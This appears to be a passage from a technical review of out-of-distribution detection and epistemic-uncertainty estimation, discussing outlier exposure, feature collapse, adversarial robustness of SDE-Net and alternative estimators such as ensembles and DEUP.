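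Training on real outliers doesn't guarantee that the detector will generalise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new kinds of object, but not on handwritten digits. The paper suggests that digits differ too much from the natural images in the other benchmarks, and that features which separate the familiar data from one foreign dataset often fail on another. *BootOOD* (2025) also warns that even carefully chosen outliers may miss the fine distinctions that matter when foreign inputs closely resemble familiar ones.

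Outlier exposure can also harm the predictions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network trained this way classified altered versions of familiar images less well than one with ordinary training. The loss had trained it to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs, including some it could otherwise have classified. The Delay-SDE-net avoids this because its classifier is separate from the prediction network. Unsuitable outliers can make its error bars too wide, but they don't change its predictions.

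*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of methods for finding unknown obstacles on the road, warns that networks may overfit to the obstacles used in training. It also notes that different methods use different outlier datasets and that few researchers have studied how much the choice matters.

### Near and far outliers in time series

According to the boundary hypothesis, a detector trained on outliers near the data will also recognise those farther away. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) tests something close to this on 158 datasets, treating each in turn as familiar and the others as foreign. A foreign dataset counts as "near" if it comes from the same kind of source as the familiar one, for example if both are heart recordings, and as "far" otherwise.

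The detectors trained on near outliers were tested on far ones, and vice versa. The table shows the share of foreign series that each detector wrongly accepted when it accepted 95 per cent of the familiar ones, so lower is better. Series in the UCR archive record one measurement at each time step, while those in the UEA archive record several.

| Training method | UCR, near test | UCR, far test | UEA, near test | UEA, far test |
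|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 12.9% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| With outliers | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| With outliers and blends | 12.5% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Classifier of familiar against outlier | 13.3% | 3.1% | 13.3% | 7.4% |

Near outliers slightly improved the detection of far ones on UCR, as the hypothesis predicts, but worsened it on UEA. All of the deterioration on UEA came from a mixed group of less common data sources, where the error rose from 1.3 to 5.6 per cent. The error fell slightly in the other five groups, which include heart recordings, motion and sound.

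The near outliers were also fewer and less varied than the far ones, so distance may not be the cause. Blending training examples to create more variety reduced the UEA error to 3.0 per cent, which suggests variety mattered at least as much as distance.

The last row is the most relevant to the OOD classifier because it covers a network trained directly to separate familiar series from outliers. That network did worse in all four columns than one trained without outliers. But Lunardi and colleagues detected foreign series by their distance from the familiar ones in the network's features, not by the classifier's output. The result shows that this training produced poorer features for measuring distance, and a test of c might turn out differently.

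The best evidence that nearby outliers help on photographs is the earlier UQGAN experiment, in which generated outliers raised the AUROC on foreign images by 14 points. Together with the UCR results, it supports the boundary hypothesis for some images and time series. Neither experiment tested regression, where a missed outlier leads to an error bar that is too narrow.

### Features that the predictor discards

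Even suitable outliers are no use to SDE-Net's classifier if the first layers have already discarded the difference between them and the data.

In the tank example, suppose the network receives humidity as well as temperature, and humidity stayed between 40 and 50 per cent during training. Changes this small have little visible effect on the pressure, so the first layers may learn to ignore humidity. At 95 per cent, moisture might affect the gauge and make the prediction wrong, but the features would be the same as at 45 per cent, so c would stay low. The network is especially likely to ignore variables that barely changed in training, even though unusual values of those variables deserve a warning.

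Researchers call this feature collapse. Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, explain that many methods counter it by requiring the features to preserve distances approximately:

**L₁ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖x₁ − x₂‖**

Here h(x) is the list of features for input x, and the double bars mean distance. The left-hand inequality prevents collapse. If L₁ is 0.5, two inputs that are 10 units apart must have features at least 5 units apart. The right-hand inequality prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features.

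Good predictions do not rule out feature collapse. Franchi and colleagues trained two small networks to separate two crescents of points, and both classified about 99 per cent of the points correctly. But the features of the two classes overlapped heavily in one network and were well separated in the other.

Pearce and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, overlap between the last-layer features of familiar and foreign images caused more missed outliers than the extrapolation problem did. Networks that had first trained on other images had less overlap. Pearce and colleagues also describe a benefit of discarding information. A foreign image rarely contains the patterns that the network detects, so its features tend to be weak or to occur in unusual combinations, which makes the prediction less confident.

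Adding features from an earlier layer can recover some of the information that the last one discards. In Ray's tests, the AUROC for house numbers was 89.9 per cent with features from the last stage alone. Adding features from an earlier stage raised it to between 91.6 and 93.7 per cent, depending on another training setting.

The Delay-SDE-net's classifier avoids this problem by using the raw inputs, but it also responds to variables that don't matter. An unusual humidity will widen the error bar even if humidity has no effect on the pressure.

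### Inputs designed to deceive

An attacker can search for inputs that the classifier handles badly, so attacks are a much harder test than a random foreign dataset. Kong and colleagues used two standard attacks to make small changes to test images so that the network would misclassify them, then measured how well its uncertainty separated the altered images from the originals. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by the same amount, in the direction that increases the classification loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit.

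Under FGSM attacks, SDE-Net did about as well as p-SGLD and better than the other methods. With large changes to the house numbers, its AUROC approached 100 per cent, while the others reached only about 90. PGD attacks were harder to detect. On handwritten digits, SDE-Net's AUROC was still above 80 per cent after 100 steps, whereas every other method had fallen below 70 per cent after 60 steps. On house numbers, SDE-Net and all the other methods except the ensemble quickly became overconfident.

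Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is the greater complexity of the house-number images. The position of the synthetic outliers may also contribute. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the PGD limit allows a digit image to move at most 8.4 units, while its noisy copies are about 56 units away. A house-number image can move only 3.5 units, and its noisy copies are about 111 units away. The altered images are therefore much closer to the familiar data than to any outlier used in training.

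Both attacks were designed to change the predicted class, and Kong and colleagues describe no attack on the uncertainty estimate. An attacker who knows the OOD classifier could try to make the prediction wrong while keeping c low. Suppose z depends on 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.05 in the direction that reduces z lowers it by 3.9, which takes c from 0.9 to 0.15. The results against PGD are therefore not evidence that SDE-Net would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

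Hein and colleagues took noise images like those used in training and changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible. For the network trained on house numbers with noise as the outliers, the AUROC fell from 100 per cent on ordinary noise to 6.2 per cent on the altered noise, so the network was nearly always more confident on the altered noise than on real house numbers. Training on outliers had failed to keep its confidence low even on images very close to them.

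To counter this, they ran a shorter version of the attack during training and taught the network to be uncertain about the resulting images. This raised the AUROC on altered noise to 100 per cent for house numbers and 99.9 per cent for CIFAR-10. The training gave less protection against altered versions of familiar photographs, where the AUROC was 77.8 per cent for house numbers and 51.2 per cent, hardly better than chance, for CIFAR-10.

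The same remedy could work for an OOD classifier. Before each update, the program would move every synthetic outlier a short distance to where c is lowest, and then train c to be high there. The distance has to be smaller than the gap between the outliers and the data, or the outliers will end up among familiar inputs and the classifier will learn to reject those inputs.

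## Does the probability of being an outlier measure epistemic uncertainty?

Suppose the OOD classifier were perfect, so that mismatched outliers were no longer a problem and c(x) was the exact probability that an input came from the outliers rather than the training distribution. Even then, σ_e·c(x) would be epistemic uncertainty only in a loose sense. It would show where training data are rare compared with the outliers. That rarity is a common cause of ignorance, but it does not determine how much the model still has to learn.

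### Missing data as a cause of ignorance

The main argument for the method is that a neural network's prediction for an input depends mostly on nearby training examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain that this is true of very flexible models because they assume little about the overall shape of the relationship they learn. A low density of training inputs near an input can therefore be a proxy for high epistemic uncertainty. But estimating a density is difficult and usually takes a lot of data.

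The classifier avoids this step because its best output under cross-entropy depends only on the density ratio p_out/p_in. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues point out that this ratio also has the advantage of not depending on how the inputs are expressed. Suppose the inputs are cube sizes, and the training cubes have sides spread evenly between 0 and 10 cm. The density over side length is the same at 1 cm and 10 cm, but the density over volume is a hundred times lower for the larger cube. Switching to volume changes the outlier density by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

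The density ratio is the right quantity for detecting outliers, but it can be a misleading measure of what a network doesn't know. Li and colleagues use an example in which the training inputs follow N(0,1) and the outliers follow N(2,1), so the ratio is exp(2x − 2). With equal numbers of each, a perfect classifier outputs an outlier probability of 0.88 at x = 2 and 0.0003 at x = −3. Yet among 1,000 training inputs, about 23 lie above 2 and only one or two below −3. The detector is right to accept x = −3, since outliers almost never occur there, but a network learns little about a region from one or two examples. Such cases are less likely when the outliers surround the data.

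Of the method's inventors, Das and colleagues call EpiOut's output only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, and Eggen and Midtfjord claim to estimate only one part of it, approximation uncertainty. Eggen and Midtfjord say that this part decreases with more training samples and with wider coverage of the input space. The classifier can respond to the coverage but not to the number of samples.

### More data of the same kind

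Suppose a network has to learn the average outcome at a familiar input, where the noise has variance 1. With n independent readings at that input, the variance of the estimated average is 1/n, so it falls from 0.01 with 100 readings to 0.0001 with 10,000. If the larger dataset comes from the same distribution, p_in and p_out don't change, so the ideal c doesn't either.

Retuning σ_e does not solve the problem. With σ_e = 2 and c = 0.05, the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1, which is correct for 100 readings. For 10,000 readings, the correct value is 0.01, so σ_e would have to fall to 0.2. But suppose a standard deviation of 2 was correct at an unfamiliar input where c = 1. If the new readings contain no information about that input, its standard deviation should stay at 2. The correct standard deviations at the two inputs now differ by a factor of 200, while the classifier's outputs still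 differ by a factor of 20, so no single value of σ_e fits both.

With unlimited data, approximation uncertainty disappears wherever training inputs occur, if the learner can find the best model in its family, but the classifier's output can stay above zero there. In the earlier bell-curve example, the linear loss gives c = 1 at x = 2. A million training inputs would include about 5,400 within 0.05 of that point. With noise of variance 1, a learner could use them to estimate the average outcome there to within about 0.014, but the epistemic error bar would still be at its maximum.

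EpiOut depends more directly on the sample, because a new reading in a gap changes the nearby labels. But with one input variable and the smallest setting, it replaces one in three candidates with real data, however many readings there are.

Suppose the readings evenly fill a range and nearly all the candidates fall inside it. About two thirds of the labels in any short stretch are then 1, whether there are 100 readings or 10,000. A classifier too smooth to single out individual readings does best by outputting about 0.67 in both cases, or 0.5 if weights offset the larger number of outliers. EpiOut can therefore respond to gaps in a sample without responding to the sample's overall size.

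### Unfamiliar inputs can be easy

How hard an input is to predict depends on the task as well as on the data nearby. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, trained a network to predict the strength of five peaks in the noise spectrum of drone propellers with two to five blades. They held out one blade count at a time for testing and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

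R² was 0.97 on the training data in both experiments. On the unseen propeller, R² was 0.89 in the experiment where it had three blades and 0.77 in the one where it had two. Three is between the blade counts in the training data, but two is outside their range, so the network had to extrapolate. A detector that recognised every unseen blade count would give c = 1 in both experiments, even though the network's predictions were clearly better for the three-blade propeller.

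A test by Li and colleagues raises the same issue for language. They took a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. They treated high uncertainty as a sign that a pair was foreign. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the familiar pairs also accepted more than 95 per cent of the foreign ones. Li and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same three answers, so the model may have been confident because it could do the task. A perfect OOD classifier would flag the SNLI pairs even if the model could label them correctly.

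Conversely, a network can make a large error on a familiar input. Suppose it draws straight lines between noise-free readings a distance h apart. The error between two readings can reach h²·K/8, where K is the largest absolute value of the true function's second derivative, which measures how sharply the function bends. With h = 1, this is 0.0125 for K = 0.1 and 0.5 for K = 4. The classifier gives the same output in both cases because it receives the same inputs.

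EpiOut partly accounts for the task, because it places outliers closer to the data where the fitted network is steep. But a steep function can be easy to predict. A steep straight line, for example, has K = 0, so the network can interpolate it without error. The fitted network may also be nearly flat where its prediction is wrong, for example if it has missed a small wave between two readings, and EpiOut would then spread the outliers widely.

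### Rival models that fit the data

De Mathelin and colleagues treat epistemic uncertainty as the spread of predictions among models that fit the data. Under this definition, it also depends on which models are allowed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with points from two classes. If the boundary between the classes has to be a straight line, every boundary that fits the data puts a certain new point in the same class. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some that fit the data put the point in the other class, so its class becomes uncertain even though the data are the same.

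The tank example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the readings are spread evenly between 0 and 25 °C, the gauge noise has a standard deviation of 2 kilopascals, and the engineer fits a curve by least squares. The table shows the standard deviation of the fitted curve in kilopascals, assuming the true curve belongs to the chosen family.

| Family of curves | 15 °C, 100 readings | 15 °C, 10,000 readings | 45 °C, 100 readings | 45 °C, 10,000 readings |
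|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic curves | 0.29 | 0.03 | 4.4 | 0.44 |
| Cubic curves | 0.32 | 0.03 | 22 | 2.2 |

At 45 °C, the epistemic standard deviation ranges from 0.09 to 22 kilopascals, but the ideal c is the same for all six combinations of curve and sample size. At 15 °C, the choice of curve matters much less because the readings determine the answer.

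The table also gives a reason to favour the classifier. An engineer who assumes a straight line and takes 10,000 readings would report an uncertainty of 0.09 kilopascals at 45 °C. If a relief valve opens at 35 °C, that figure is far too small, because no straight line can describe the valve's effect. The classifier would still give a warning, since it does not rely on the chosen family being correct.

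Li and colleagues found a similar effect in an image classifier. They trained a Bayesian final layer on features from a pretrained network to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the layer's epistemic uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting foreign images, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer. They conclude that estimating epistemic uncertainty and detecting OOD inputs are different problems, since foreign inputs still exist when little uncertainty about a model's parameters remains. Conversely, a high probability of being foreign does not mean that the predictions of the models under consideration differ.

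EpiOut does not test whether networks disagree either, because it uses the slope of only one fitted network. Another network that fits the readings equally well might have a different slope and therefore produce different outliers. Comparing the two would require training an ensemble.

### Does "epistemic" have one meaning?

Some of the disagreement about c comes from the word "epistemic". In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues note that researchers have defined it by the density of the data, by the information a new observation would provide, and by the variance of predictions. These quantities can differ widely. They argue that two terms are too few, and that researchers should start from the decision they want to make and the loss from getting it wrong. One part of their proposal is a more exact definition of the uncertainty that data can remove:

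**reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data**

For predictions judged by squared error, the uncertainty is the variance of the predicted distribution. How much of it can be reduced also depends on the learning method and on which data one plans to collect. Suppose the tank's predicted variance at 45 °C is 404, of which 400 is epistemic and 4 is gauge noise. The reducible part is 400 if the engineer can take readings at 45 °C, but 0 if the tank can never be heated above 25 °C and the model allows any behaviour above that temperature. The classifier's output is the same in both cases. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes in its title that "epistemic" and "reducible" are synonyms.

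Other estimators also differ from the quantity they are meant to measure. Mucsányi and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), found that existing estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are entangled. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is partly because the estimators are inaccurate when data are limited. The fact that noise in the outcomes cannot affect c does not make c a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

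An inaccurate estimate can still be useful. Bickford Smith and colleagues examined BALD, a score for how much information one new label is expected to give about a Bayesian model's parameters. In their setups, BALD tended to estimate the long-run reduction in uncertainty less accurately than the model's total uncertainty did, but it selected better training data. They suggest that active learning depends more on what the next few labels contribute than on what unlimited data would.

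### Estimating disagreement or error directly

An ensemble's estimate can reflect all three factors that c does not, because more data, an easier function or a narrower model family will usually bring the members' predictions closer together. Foglia and colleagues describe ensembles as accurate but computationally demanding, and give a rule of thumb that approximations to Bayesian methods tend to be less accurate when they use less computation.

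Direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), which Lahlou and colleagues published in 2023, estimates uncertainty from error instead of disagreement. A second network learns to predict the first network's error on data outside the first network's training set, and the method subtracts an estimate of the noise. If the predicted squared error is 6.25 and the noise variance is 4, the excess is 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 kilopascals. This excess includes errors from a wrong model family, which the Delay-SDE-net would count as noise. But DEUP needs a separate noise estimate, and it needs outcomes for unfamiliar inputs to predict error reliably on them.

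Foglia and colleagues estimate the noise from repeated measurements. Their method extends an approach that Johnson and colleagues proposed for classification in 2024, and it trains on two independent outcomes for each input. The network predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second with the first as an extra input. If the network has learned the correct distribution at x, the first outcome doesn't change its prediction of the second, because the noise in the two measurements is independent. A second prediction that depends on the first outcome therefore shows that the network hasn't fully learned the distribution at x.

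For example, suppose the engineer records whether the tank is in the sun, but the network has not learned to use this input. The average pressure is 110 kilopascals in the sun and 100 in the shade, and both conditions are equally common. Before seeing a reading, the network predicts 105. After a first reading of 109, it should predict almost 110 for the second, because the tank is probably in the sun. The covariance between its two answers measures this dependence:

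**covariance at x = variance of the true averages among inputs that the network treats alike**

Here the covariance is 25, which gives an epistemic standard deviation of 5 kilopascals. With gauge noise of variance 4, the total variance is 29. The noise in the two readings has to be independent. If the engineer copied each reading to make a pair, both copies would have the same noise, the covariance would be 29, and the method would estimate only the total uncertainty.

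In an artificial test, changing the amount of noise did not affect this epistemic estimate. In a wind-tunnel test, Foglia and colleagues trained on air speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 metres per second and tested at 4.7. The average covariance rose more than tenfold, though it varied greatly between training runs. In the two propeller tests, it rose by 49 per cent for the unseen three-bladed propeller and by 139 per cent for the two-bladed one, which was harder to predict.

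The mathematical guarantee requires a calibrated network, one whose predicted distribution is correct on average over the inputs it treats alike. Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to OOD inputs. A large covariance on such inputs still indicates a fault in the model, because the true outcomes are independent, but a small covariance does not prove that the prediction is good.

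| Estimator | What it measures | What it needs that the classifier does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Disagreement between networks that fit the same data | Several trained networks, all run for every prediction |
| DEUP | Expected error beyond the noise | Errors on data not used to train the predictor, and a separate noise estimate |
| Two answers | Differences between inputs that the network treats alike | Two independent outcomes per training input, a calibrated network and repeated evaluations |

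All three methods use outcomes to set the size of the error bar, so they need no σ_e. A user with some outcomes for unfamiliar inputs could combine the two approaches by giving c(x) to DEUP's second network as an extra input. The network could then learn how large the errors usually are at each level of c, so the user wouldn't have to assume that errors grow in proportion to c.
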